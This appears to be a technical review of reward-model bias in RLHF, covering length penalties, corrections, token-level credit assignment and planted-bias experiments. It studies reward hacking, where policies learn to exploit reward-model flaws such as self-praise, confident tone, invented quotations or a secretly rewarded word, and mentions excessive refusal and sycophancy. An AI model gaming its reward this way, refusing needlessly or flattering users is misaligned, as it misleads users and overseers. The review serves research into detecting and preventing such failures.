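| Chance that a correct answer is the more confident one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
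| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but it also made the policy less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. The policy's confidence also became a less reliable sign of which answers were right. The runs at λ = 0 used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps and showed none of these changes, so the penalty must have caused them. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth, didn't change significantly (last row).

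Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their account, the policy could no longer gain reward by writing more, so it gained reward by sounding sure. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that the same reward model gives hedging lower scores. A hedge also uses tokens, so with the length penalty in place the policy loses reward for it twice.

The evidence that accuracy fell is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy widened by 19 percentage points, from 24 to 43. Falling accuracy accounts for 15 of those points and rising confidence for only 4. A more confident tone wouldn't by itself make a model lose factual knowledge. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the reward model rewarded confidence in the trained policy's answers. They suggest testing this by regressing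 the reward model's scores on stated confidence among answers to the same question, with length held fixed.

They also did not count refusals. A refusal is short and would be marked wrong on TriviaQA, so more refusals could explain some of the drop. They think this is unlikely, but another experiment makes it worth checking. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied Singhal and colleagues' length penalty to three other models, and answer quality still declined late in training. The remaining fault they identified was excessive refusal. They showed examples of it but did not measure whether excessive refusal was more common with the penalty than without it.

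The size of the effect is uncertain too. At λ = 8, the 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29 to 52 percent. Sampling error from using 1,000 questions would account for only about 3 points either way, so most of that width must come from differences between the four runs, some of which probably lost much more accuracy than others. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy are too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

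The main experiment also used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, so it shows that a length penalty can do this kind of damage but not how often it does. Larger models may store facts more robustly, and a developer who tuned λ might find a value that shortens answers with little damage. However, there is no reason to think the reward model was unusually poor, since it led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it. Wang and colleagues (2026) later audited it with rewrites that changed one feature of an answer and kept its length the same. Of 17 candidate features, 10 raised the reward model's score even though a strong language-model judge rated them negatively. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official, and a policy under a length penalty could still exploit them.

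Penalties have also had mixed results with DPO. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) subtracted a multiple of the answer's length inside the DPO loss. The trained models wrote shorter answers, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variation in the implicit reward of their own answers. In one setting on Reddit summaries, the win rate fell from about 56 to 45 percent. The paper reports that this drop is not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. Each setting was run only once, so neither calculation includes the variation between runs, which was large in the GRPO experiment.

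### Why a test on fixed answers can miss the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a stored set of answers. They might confirm that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it still picks the better answer as often as before. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can establish that the correction will work in training, even one that includes the true quality of every stored answer.

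Training replaces the stored answers with new ones, and what happens to those depends on how length, confidence and quality go together in the policy's own writing. Suppose the reward model's score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and that the correction removes length perfectly. Removing the reward for length makes the policy write less. Any other property that tends to come with long answers then becomes less common, and any property that comes with short answers becomes more common. In the simple case of normally distributed features, the change in the average of another feature is

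change = − corr(length, that feature) / β

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The table adapts the example in the proof, with β set to 1. It shows four starting policies trained with the same corrected reward model.

| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
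| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The correction succeeds for policy A, whose long answers were worse, so discouraging them raised quality. Policy B also improves, but it becomes more confident, a side effect that measuring quality alone would not detect. Policy C becomes more confident while its quality falls, which is bias substitution. Policy D's long answers were better because they contained more, so the correction removed something useful, which Lamparth and colleagues call overcorrection. The stored answers, the reward model and the correction are the same in all four cases, so any test on those answers gives the same result.

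The proof allows one exception, when the stored answers come from the starting policy and the developer knows β. The developer can then estimate the outcome of training by giving more weight to the stored answers that training would favour. This works poorly when training leads to answers that the starting policy almost never writes, and the developer most needs a warning in those cases.

A correction for length usually also changes the spread of the scores, which tests that only rank answers can't detect. For example, halving every score leaves the rankings the same, but the policy then trains as if the KL penalty were twice as strong. Part of the correction's effect on the policy may therefore be unrelated to length.

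Lamparth and colleagues count any change in a second unwanted feature as substitution, even a decrease, so a penalty that reduced both padding and overconfidence would not count as a clean success. In the published version of the example, the second feature becomes less common after the correction. This doesn't affect the proof, because reversing the sign of one correlation gives the increases in the table. But substitution in this sense does not by itself show that the policy has found a new exploit.

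A proof that tests can fail also doesn't show how badly they fail in practice, but *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) gives some evidence. It trained a policy on each of ten reward models, whose training labels contained progressively more errors. With PPO, the rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.61, so accuracy only partly predicted policy quality. In a smaller comparison by Ivison and colleagues, the reward model with the best RewardBench score of four produced the weakest PPO policy. However, the policies' average scores differed by only 1.2 points and each came from a single run, so that ranking could easily be due to chance.

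### Two corrections under selection

To see whether this matters for published methods, Lamparth and colleagues tested the calibration method of Huang, Qiu and colleagues and the activation method of Fein and colleagues on five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each question, and each reward model picked the highest-scoring one. This takes less compute than training a policy, but it also depends on which new answers the reward model scores highest.

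They measured the correlation between score and length in two ways. The pooled correlation combines the answers to all questions. The within-question correlation compares only answers to the same question. The reward model here also chooses between answers to the same question, and GRPO's advantages depend on that comparison.

Averaged over the five reward models, calibration reduced the size of the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval questions from 0.32 to 0.04, but the within-question correlation grew slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The table shows the within-question correlation for each reward model, followed by the length-controlled win rate of the calibrated model's picks against the original model's picks.

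| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after calibration | Correlation after removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
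| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration can remove the correlation between length and reward across questions but create one within each question. Suppose one question asks for a definition, and answers of 50, 100 and 150 words all score 1. Another asks for an essay plan, and answers of 250, 300 and 350 words all score 3. Length doesn't affect the score on either question, but a straight line fitted to all six points rises by 0.86 for every 100 words. Subtracting that line brings the pooled correlation to zero, but it also introduces a length penalty of 0.86 points per 100 words on both questions, where there was no length bias before.

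On school mathematics problems, calibration had the opposite effect. Afterward, all five reward models had a positive within-question correlation, and for the four newer ones it was larger in magnitude than before. This is likely because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the fitted curve falls as length increases and subtracting it gives longer solutions a bonus. The share of correct solutions among AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks dropped from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

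Removing the direction did better overall. On AlpacaEval, it brought the within-question correlation with length closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the picks of four. The fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, made worse picks, which won only 46.2 percent of comparisons, even though its correlation with length fell almost to zero. The removed direction may also have carried useful information about content, or the model may have shifted towards another unwanted feature. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't measure any other unwanted features. On the mathematics problems, removing the direction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but almost all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, and the other four changed by at most 0.2 points.

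The comparison between the two methods probably favours the activation method. Fein and Lamparth wrote both the paper that introduced it and the paper that retested it. They estimated the direction from long and short answers to the same question, which matches the test, whereas the calibration works on pooled data. They also ran the calibration at only one strength, although its inventors report that a stronger setting works best on RewardBench. The differences in win rate after calibration are under 2 points, and the length-controlled win rate isn't fully independent of length. None of this affects the main finding, that a pooled correlation near zero is poor evidence that a reward model will ignore length when comparing answers to the same question.

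### What a sound control has to report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, most of them concerned with length. In five, quality fell after the correction in at least one setting. For two of those five, the calibration and the activation method, the evidence comes from the retest above. Another twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out side effects. The remaining thirteen either did not measure the correction's effect on policy quality or did not isolate it. None of the 30 reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

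This standard is demanding, and a method that doesn't meet it hasn't necessarily failed. Shen and colleagues (2023), for example, trained a small additional model to capture the effect of length and discarded it before PPO. Human judges preferred the resulting policy's shorter answers to those of ordinary PPO 57 percent of the time. Because the judges were human, a language model's bias toward length or bold type can't explain the result. The survey still lists the method as uncertified because nobody measured what else changed.

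Most of what is missing would be cheap to collect. Drawing on the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues, a study that claims to have controlled for length should include:

- training runs, or selection among many fresh answers, with and without the correction, from the same starting model and with several seeds;
- the length, stated confidence, sycophancy and formatting of the new answers, not just their length;
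- the correlation between score and length among answers to the same question;
- more than one measure of quality, with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria;
- the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction;
- results for weaker versions of the correction;
- a repeat with a starting model from another family.

The GRPO experiment shows why one measure of quality is not enough. A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that λ = 8 shortened answers by a sixth without lowering their quality. Testing weaker versions of the correction helps explain a loss of quality. If half the correction improves answers and the full correction makes them worse, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing something that readers value.

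Sycophancy belongs on the list even though it didn't change significantly in that experiment. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than replies that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. Disagreeing with someone usually takes explanation. If a policy's answers follow this pattern, a length penalty could push it towards agreement even when the reward model doesn't score agreement higher.

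Researchers still need to check the trained policy after correcting several features at once, because no list of features can be complete. Most researchers, for example, would not have listed the triple spaces that Skywork-Llama-8B rewards. Even a careful study can therefore show only that the features it measured did not get worse.

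## Whether finer credit assignment helps

Another proposed remedy keeps the reward model's score but divides it more precisely among the tokens. Zhang counts 56 methods for doing this with language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. A more precise division would stop surface features of a good answer, such as commas and headings, from getting as much credit as its advice, but that undeserved credit already averages to zero over many rollouts. The harder case is a list marker that does raise the score because the reward model overrates lists.

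### What a new division leaves unchanged

In 1999, Ng and colleagues described potential-based shaping, a way to add rewards during a task without changing which behaviour is best. Every partly written answer gets a number Φ, its potential, which may depend only on the text so far. Each new token then earns an extra reward of

F = Φ(text after the token) − Φ(text before it)

When these differences are summed over a whole answer, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the final potential minus the initial one. The initial potential depends only on the question, so if the final potential is always 0, shaping changes the total reward for every answer to that question by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the same, with or without a KL penalty.

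The critic's forecasts can serve as the potential. For the four-token answer from earlier, which scored 1, they give these rewards:

| Token | Potential before | Potential after | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| • | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| earlier | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| bedtimes | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The total is now 0.8, and every other answer to the question also loses 0.2. If the reward model overrates lists by half a point, the shaped rewards do too. With an accurate critic, most of that excess falls on the bullet, the token that caused it.

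Shaping can reduce noise, however. In the formula for the signal-to-noise ratio, σ is the variation in reward from the rest of the answer, and dividing the reward precisely removes some of it. If this halves σ, then with the invented numbers used earlier, the ratio per batch rises from 2.1 to 4.2 for opening a list and from 1.4 to 2.8 for checking a calculation. The policy then needs a quarter as many rollouts to learn either one. Training already pushed the policy toward lists in about 98 percent of batches, so that figure has little room to rise, while the figure for checking rises from about 92 percent to more than 99. In a run of fixed length, finer credit could therefore help good habits catch up with lists, although it would also teach the policy to write lists sooner.

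An experiment on toxic language comes close to isolating this effect. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used PPO to train GPT-2 to continue web text without toxicity, with a toxicity classifier as the reward model. In one version, the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the other, the policy received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in the toxicity of the text so far. These drops add up to a constant minus the final toxicity, so the two versions rank finished texts identically.

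The sentence rewards lowered toxicity scores more than the whole-text reward did. Wu, Hu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each prompt, took the highest toxicity score among them, and averaged these scores across prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The text also stayed more fluent with sentence rewards. But the classifier that supplied the reward also scored the results, so the experiment shows only that the policy optimized the same reward more efficiently. Presumably it would also learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes more efficiently.

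### Dividing the score by attention

A reward model built on the transformer architecture computes attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each token when it produces its score. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these weights to divide the score:

1. Take the attention weights from the reward model's last layer and average them over its parallel attention heads.
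2. Rescale them so that they sum to 1 over the answer.
3. Pay each token its share of the score, or pay part of the score this way and leave the rest on the last token.

The method needs almost no extra computation. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training in three settings, including dialogue, and use Ng's theorem to prove that the best policy stays the same.

One weakness of the proof is that Ng's potential depends only on the text so far, whereas the score and the attention weights come from the finished answer, which later tokens can still change. Suppose four tokens get equal shares of the score, and a bad last word lowers it from 1 to 0. Only a quarter of that loss falls on the last word. PPO counts only the rewards from a token onward, so it doesn't penalize the last word for the three quarters that fall on earlier tokens. Chan and colleagues note that the finished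 answer is fixed if the policy always picks its most probable token, and suggest averaging over possible endings when it samples. With ordinary sampling, the totals still rank finished answers correctly, but the updates give later tokens too little credit.

Attention may also be a poor guide to what caused a score. *SCAR* (2025) calls it a heuristic proxy and uses Shapley values instead. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that segment is added to different combinations of the other segments. Shapley values should measure more accurately what the reward model responds to. If it responds to bullets, an accurate measure will give bullets more of the credit.

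### Token rewards from DPO

In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong and colleagues first train a model with DPO, then use its implicit reward for each token (β times the log-ratio) as a reward in PPO. For an ideal DPO model, these token rewards add up to the true reward plus a constant, as Rafailov and colleagues showed, so PPO would have the same target as with the true reward.

A real DPO model adds its own errors to the total reward. If DPO has made every token slightly more probable, for instance, a policy trained on these rewards would earn slightly more for each token it wrote. *S2T-RLHF* also lists the method's dependence on DPO's model of preferences as a limitation. Because this approach replaces the reward model's score with another estimate of it, potential-based shaping offers no protection if the new estimate is worse.

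### From sentences to tokens

*S2T-RLHF* argues that single tokens are too small a unit for dividing a noisy score, since raters judge claims and sentences. The method works in two stages. It first deletes one word at a time from each sentence, normally a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and scores the whole answer again. The changes in score show how much the answer's reward depends on each sentence, and a bargaining formula turns them into shares that sum to 1. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In practice, the software applies the result to the answer's advantage A:

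Aₜ = A · [ (1 − m) + m · clip(wₜ / w̄) ]

Here wₜ is the token's share, w̄ is the average share, m sets how strongly the shares count, and clip keeps the ratio within limits.

*S2T-RLHF* also argues that coarse credit might encourage reward hacking, but its conclusion doesn't follow. The paper is right that when the critic is inaccurate, the advantages of nearly all the tokens in an answer tend to have the same sign. It concludes that a few tokens or patterns with a large influence on the reward model can then dominate the updates, which increases the risk of reward hacking. But a pattern with a large influence on the reward model has a large D, the difference it makes to the expected score, and finer credit doesn't reduce D. The paper also acknowledges that dividing the reward can't correct a biased reward model.

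Its experiments don't test the theory. They measured divergence from the starting model, reward, the randomness of the policy's choices and win rates for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. They did not compare answer lengths or formatting, or plant a bias in the reward model to see how quickly the policy exploited it. GPT-4o-mini preferred the method's answers about 53 percent of the time and those of ordinary RLHF 36.5 percent. Some of that gap could come from the judge favoring longer answers or lists.

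The training curves are ambiguous too. Late in training, the full method had a higher average KL divergence than ordinary RLHF (0.0084 against 0.0052) and a higher measured reward. Both more efficient learning and the early part of over-optimisation would produce this pattern.

The paper has better evidence that dividing the reward very finely can make training unstable. In one run at a high learning rate, the measured reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of training under both the attention method and *SCAR*, but not under *S2T-RLHF*. This was a failure to optimise the reward, not reward hacking. The exact shares may not matter much, since giving every sentence an equal share had a win rate of 51.4 percent against ordinary RLHF, compared with 53.3 percent for the bargaining formula. The full method made each training step 81.5 percent slower than ordinary RLHF.

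### Multiplying the advantage can create a bias

The formula in *S2T-RLHF* multiplies an advantage, whereas potential-based shaping adds a reward. Multiplication can stop borrowed credit from averaging to zero. Suppose that an answer is going well, so that its average advantage from this point is a, whether the policy opens a list or continues in prose. The list has no effect on the score, so D is 0. If the list marker gets weight w₁ and the first word of prose gets w₀, the expected update to the list's logit is

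p(1 − p) · a · (w₁ − w₀)

With p at 0.3, a at 0.5, w₁ at 1.5 and w₀ at 1, the update is about 0.05, slightly more than the 0.042 from a list that really raises the score by 0.2. When an answer is going badly, a is negative and the push reverses, so much of the effect may cancel overall. Still, the policy could learn to use heavily weighted tokens in answers that are going well, even if those tokens contribute nothing. The random weights in Li and colleagues' experiment could not have this effect because they did not depend on which token the policy chose. The effect is a prediction from the formula, and measuring it would require a feature known not to affect the reward.

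The scale of the weights matters as well. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) makes the token weights in each answer sum to 1 so that longer answers don't get larger total updates. As a side effect, each token of a long bad answer gets a smaller penalty, as it does when the loss is divided by length. *S2T-RLHF* avoids this problem because its unclipped weights average 1.

### Labels on spans

Wu, Hu and colleagues also trained a model to write long answers to questions, and there they collected new information from people. Annotators read an answer together with reference passages and marked three kinds of error:

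- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, judged for each part of a sentence;
- false or unverifiable facts, judged for each sentence;
- missing information, judged for the whole answer.

Each kind of error had its own reward model. During PPO, each model scored segments of text, and the last token of each segment received the score multiplied by a weight the developer chose.

These labels record what is wrong with an answer, which a choice between two answers does not, so they can change what training rewards. An annotator who looks for false, irrelevant and missing information has no reason to mark a plain sentence as worse than a bullet. But she could still miss an error in a confident sentence, so a reward model trained on her labels might favour a confident tone.

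Annotators agreed more often about each kind of error than about which of two answers was better, and both tasks took about six minutes per question. The model trained using the error labels made fewer errors of every kind than one trained on preferences, in both automatic and human evaluations. This comparison changed both what people labelled and where the rewards were placed, so it can't show how much the finer placement contributed, whereas the toxicity experiment changed only the placement.

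### When rewards add up

Span rewards are added together, so the total can grow with the number of spans. In an illustration by Wu, Hu and colleagues, a model answers a question about boiling water at high altitude. Its first sentence is relevant but false, and gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The second is relevant and true, and gets 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factuality. Completeness adds 0.3 at the end, for a total of 0.9. Another true and relevant sentence would add 0.8, even if the reader didn't need it.

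A policy can raise its total reward by writing more segments when the average segment earns a positive reward, or by stopping early when the average is negative. The relevance reward model limits padding by penalising repetition, but it can't penalise padding it doesn't detect. Dividing one score among the tokens avoids the problem, because the total stays the same however many tokens there are.

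Cheng and colleagues propose another solution in *Stop Summation* (2025), a paper on reasoning with step-by-step rewards. They value a point in an answer by the lowest reward among the remaining steps, instead of by the sum of those rewards. The table applies both rules to an invented answer.

| Step rewards | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| The same, plus a restatement worth 0.95 | 3.55 | 0.8 |
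| The same, plus a bad step worth 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

Even the bad step raises the solution's score when step rewards are summed. If the score is the minimum step reward instead, the restatement adds nothing and the bad step gives the whole solution a low score. Taking the minimum suits mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof. It suits everyday advice less well, because adding a useful tip can never raise the minimum. It could also make a biased reward model more harmful. If the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues found also applies to single sentences, one honest "I'm not sure" could determine the score of an entire answer.

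### Results from mathematics, code and tool use

The clearest gains from finer credit come from tasks where a program can check the answer. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Their method, P2T, estimates how much the step's score would change if a padding token replaced a given token. Testing every token separately would be slow, so P2T approximates all the changes at once:

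Iₜ ≈ (gradient of the score with respect to token t's embedding) · (token t's embedding − the padding token's embedding)

An embedding is the vector that represents a token inside the network. P2T gives every token the score of its step, plus a bonus or penalty proportional to the size of Iₜ, and adds this to the usual GRPO advantage. Each token receives only the reward of its own step, so rewards from later steps don't accumulate.

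A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 48.0 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks after ordinary GRPO. Adding the process reward model's step scores raised this to 50.6 percent by providing new information about which steps are right, and dividing the same scores among tokens raised it to 53.8 percent. With a weaker process reward model, the full method reached only 50.0 percent, so precise division didn't make up for poor scores. The experiments measured accuracy and training speed, but not whether the method changes answer length or makes the process reward model easier to exploit.

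P2T uses the size of Iₜ but not its sign, so a token that lowered the score of a good step gets a bonus just like one that raised it. Using the sign gave worse results, at 52.6 percent. The choice of comparison also matters because, as Zhang points out, different comparisons define different quantities. P2T compares a token with padding, while *S2T-RLHF* compares a sentence with the same sentence with one word removed. Neither comparison gives D, which compares a token with what the policy would otherwise have written.

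*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers training on several rewards at once, such as correct format and correct content. Its method, MRTPO, divides each reward among the tokens separately. It runs the policy over its own finished answer twice, once with all the checking information in the prompt (such as the required format and the correct result) and once without the information for one reward. Tokens whose predictions change most between the two runs get a larger share of that reward's advantage.

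In their tool-use experiments, finer credit sped up the learning of a surface feature. The model had to wrap its reasoning in particular tags and then call the right function. After ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the required format in 97 percent of test cases with MRTPO, 4 percent with GRPO, and 2 percent with GDPO, which also computes a separate advantage for each reward but spreads it evenly over the answer. Final accuracy, however, was similar with MRTPO and GDPO. The format was a legitimate requirement here, but the same method could presumably teach a format just as quickly if the reward favoured it by mistake.

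Finer credit can also shorten answers. When Zhai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write database queries, its responses were 40 percent shorter with MRTPO than with GDPO, and average accuracy was slightly higher. Their explanation is that reasoning earned less credit when it didn't affect the query. If a reward model favours length, though, every extra sentence would affect the reward and so could still earn credit.

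A control with a larger model supports the claim that it matters which tokens get the most weight. MRTPO's average accuracy on the database tasks was 73.2 percent, but when the researchers shuffled its weights among the tokens of each answer, accuracy fell to 71.0 percent, slightly below GDPO's 71.6. Well-chosen weights can therefore help, which the earlier experiment with random weights could not establish.

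None of this necessarily carries over to human preferences, because MRTPO needs a statement in words of what each reward is based on, and a rater who only chooses between two answers doesn't give one. Zhai and colleagues note that a reward for length can't be assigned to particular tokens this way. They also warn that more efficient training makes misspecified rewards easier to optimise.

A direct test would be to plant a known preference for lists in a reward model, then train one policy with uniform credit and another with finer credit. Comparing how often the two policies write lists after the same number of training steps would show which one learns the exploit faster. The same comparison at equal measured reward would show whether finer credit makes the policy rely more on lists or on content to raise its score.

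## How training finds an exploit

Researchers ran several experiments with planted flaws in 2026, mainly to learn which flaws a policy comes to exploit and when.

Training finds an exploit when some rollouts already contain a surface feature, answers with that feature score higher on average, and the update makes it more frequent in the next batch. The policy doesn't have to represent the rater's weakness or intend to use it. The word "goblin" could have spread through OpenAI's models this way.

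### From 5 percent to most answers

Assume a step size of 1, so that each training step adds exactly p(1 − p) · D to the feature's logit, where p is its current frequency and D, the amount by which it raises the score, is 0.5. At a starting frequency of 5 percent, the first step adds about 0.024 to the logit, which raises the frequency to 5.1 percent. Repeating the calculation gives these frequencies:

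| Training steps | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the feature | 5% | 6% | 9% | 13% | 24% | 48% | 75% | 91% |

The first 20 steps add about four percentage points, while the ten steps from 40 to 50 add 24. The rise speeds up because the factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50 percent. The rule never changes, although the rise would look like a sudden discovery of the feature on a graph. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a more exact version for GRPO, in which the probability of success at one iteration determines the probability at the next. A probability of 1 is almost always a fixed point, but there can be others, so the probability could stop rising before it reaches 1.

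In this calculation, training takes much longer to amplify a feature that is rare at the start. A feature that starts at 1 percent needs about 170 steps to reach 5 percent, and one that starts at 0.1 percent needs nearly 2,000.

Real training seems to be less sensitive to rarity than the formula predicts. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and was secretly rewarded for using a single word. "Forgotten" started in 7.8 percent of the stories and reached half of them in 11 steps. "Copper" started in 0.31 percent and took 45 steps, about four times as long, whereas the formula predicts about 20 times. "Tuesday", which has no natural place in such a story, rose from 0.16 percent of the stories to 48 percent after 100 steps.

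The optimiser could explain the difference. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, so a small but steady gradient can move the model by a normal amount. If the logit rose by the same amount at every step, each doubling of the starting frequency would save a fixed number of steps. Prime Intellect reports roughly this pattern for words that started above 1 percent, where each doubling saved three to five steps. But only two of its words started between 1 and 50 percent. The lowest starting rates are also very uncertain, because they correspond to only one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories.

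Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits are slow to emerge but not safe. This can hold only for exploits that appear at all. A 100-step run with 128 stories per step produces 12,800 stories, enough for "Tuesday" to appear about 20 times even without training. A behaviour that occurs in one in ten million stories would have about a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in that run. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* similarly argues that a run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the hack is rare enough relative to the number of completions. It also notes that such low rates are hard to estimate, because many different texts can carry out the same hack.

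### When the real task has stopped teaching

An exploit also competes with everything else that affects the score. Prime Intellect tested this by rewarding the word "silver" in short texts that also had to meet visible requirements, such as exactly five sentences and no commas. The researchers varied how these requirements counted towards the reward and recorded when half the answers contained the word.

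| Visible reward | What it did during training | Steps until half the answers said "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements must be met | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word "silver" spread fastest when the visible reward was almost impossible to earn, and more slowly when the policy could still improve at the task. Because there is only one figure per setting, the gap between 47 and 58 steps may be due to chance, but the gap between 38 and 77 is less likely to be. In another run, the researchers banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains. The ban made hacking easier, apparently because it also ruled out many useful words and so capped the visible reward.

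GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify the reward for an exploit when the answers otherwise score about the same. Suppose the word "silver" adds 0.1 to the score and appears in one of eight answers. If the answers are otherwise equal, the one with the word gets an advantage of 2.6. If their scores on the visible task vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the word adds only about 0.4 to that answer's advantage. A task that is too easy or too hard produces similar scores, which leaves the exploit as the main difference between answers.

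### Planted biases in rubric-based training

The most detailed planted-bias study concerns rubric-based training, in which a language-model judge scores answers against a list of written criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two kinds of task, following detailed instructions and answering health questions. One judge gave each answer a clean score. A second judge checked only for a planted feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. The researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the reward diverged from the clean score.

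They planted four biases, one per run:

- lexical: particular words or phrases, such as "empower" in the instruction tasks or a closing "feel free" in the health answers;
- tone: polite or reassuring phrases, typically at the end;
- self-praise: a statement that the answer is good or meets the request;
- format: a rigid three-part structure.

Onset is the first step at which both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among the highest-scoring answers pass set thresholds. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. To explain the differences in onset, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This is the odds of finding the feature in an answer that did the task well divided by the odds of finding it in one that didn't. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers.

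| Planted bias | Task | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Lexical | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Lexical | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Tone | Instructions | None | Not reported |
| Format | Health | None | Not reported |

Hacking also made the model worse at its task. On the health benchmark, the starting model scored 42.8 and a model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, but the one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1.

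Wang and colleagues conclude that training discovers a bias sooner when the feature is closely entangled with real task success, because training reinforces the feature along with the good answers that contain it. The ranking roughly fits this explanation, but there are only six runs, and the pattern depends heavily on the two self-praise runs.

The mechanism is also doubtful. As explained earlier, the credit a closing phrase gets from the rest of a good answer averages to zero, so appearing in good answers shouldn't by itself make the phrase more common. A low odds ratio could still matter if the feature damages the answer, for example if a self-praising postscript breaks an instruction about length, because the damage would offset part of the bonus. But if half the answers without self-praise succeed, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 35 percent of answers with it would succeed. Even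 if success were worth a full point, D would fall only from 0.5 to 0.35. That would delay onset by a factor of about 1.4, whereas self-praise took four to seven times as long as the lexical and tone biases on the same tasks.

Starting frequency is a simpler explanation for much of that gap. The bonus thresholds correspond to the feature appearing in about 16 to 24 percent of answers, so onset measures how long the feature took to become fairly common. A feature that starts at 5 percent will reach that range long before one that starts at 0.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that two of the eight runs showed no hacking because the features were rare. Testing how well starting frequency and the odds ratio each predict onset across many more biases would help separate their effects.

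The second part of their account explains how fast an exploit spreads after onset. In five of the six runs it spread quickly, but the three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent, whatever the size of the bonus. The researchers then asked the untrained model directly for each pattern. It produced the lexical pattern in every trial, the tone pattern in 99 percent and self-praise in 95 percent, but the format in only 66 percent. They conclude that a policy's ability to produce a pattern limits how fully it can exploit the bias. This is plausible, since an incomplete format earns no bonus. However, a model that succeeds two times in three on request could presumably get well past 30 percent, and only one run was slow. The format may also have suited only some of the tasks.

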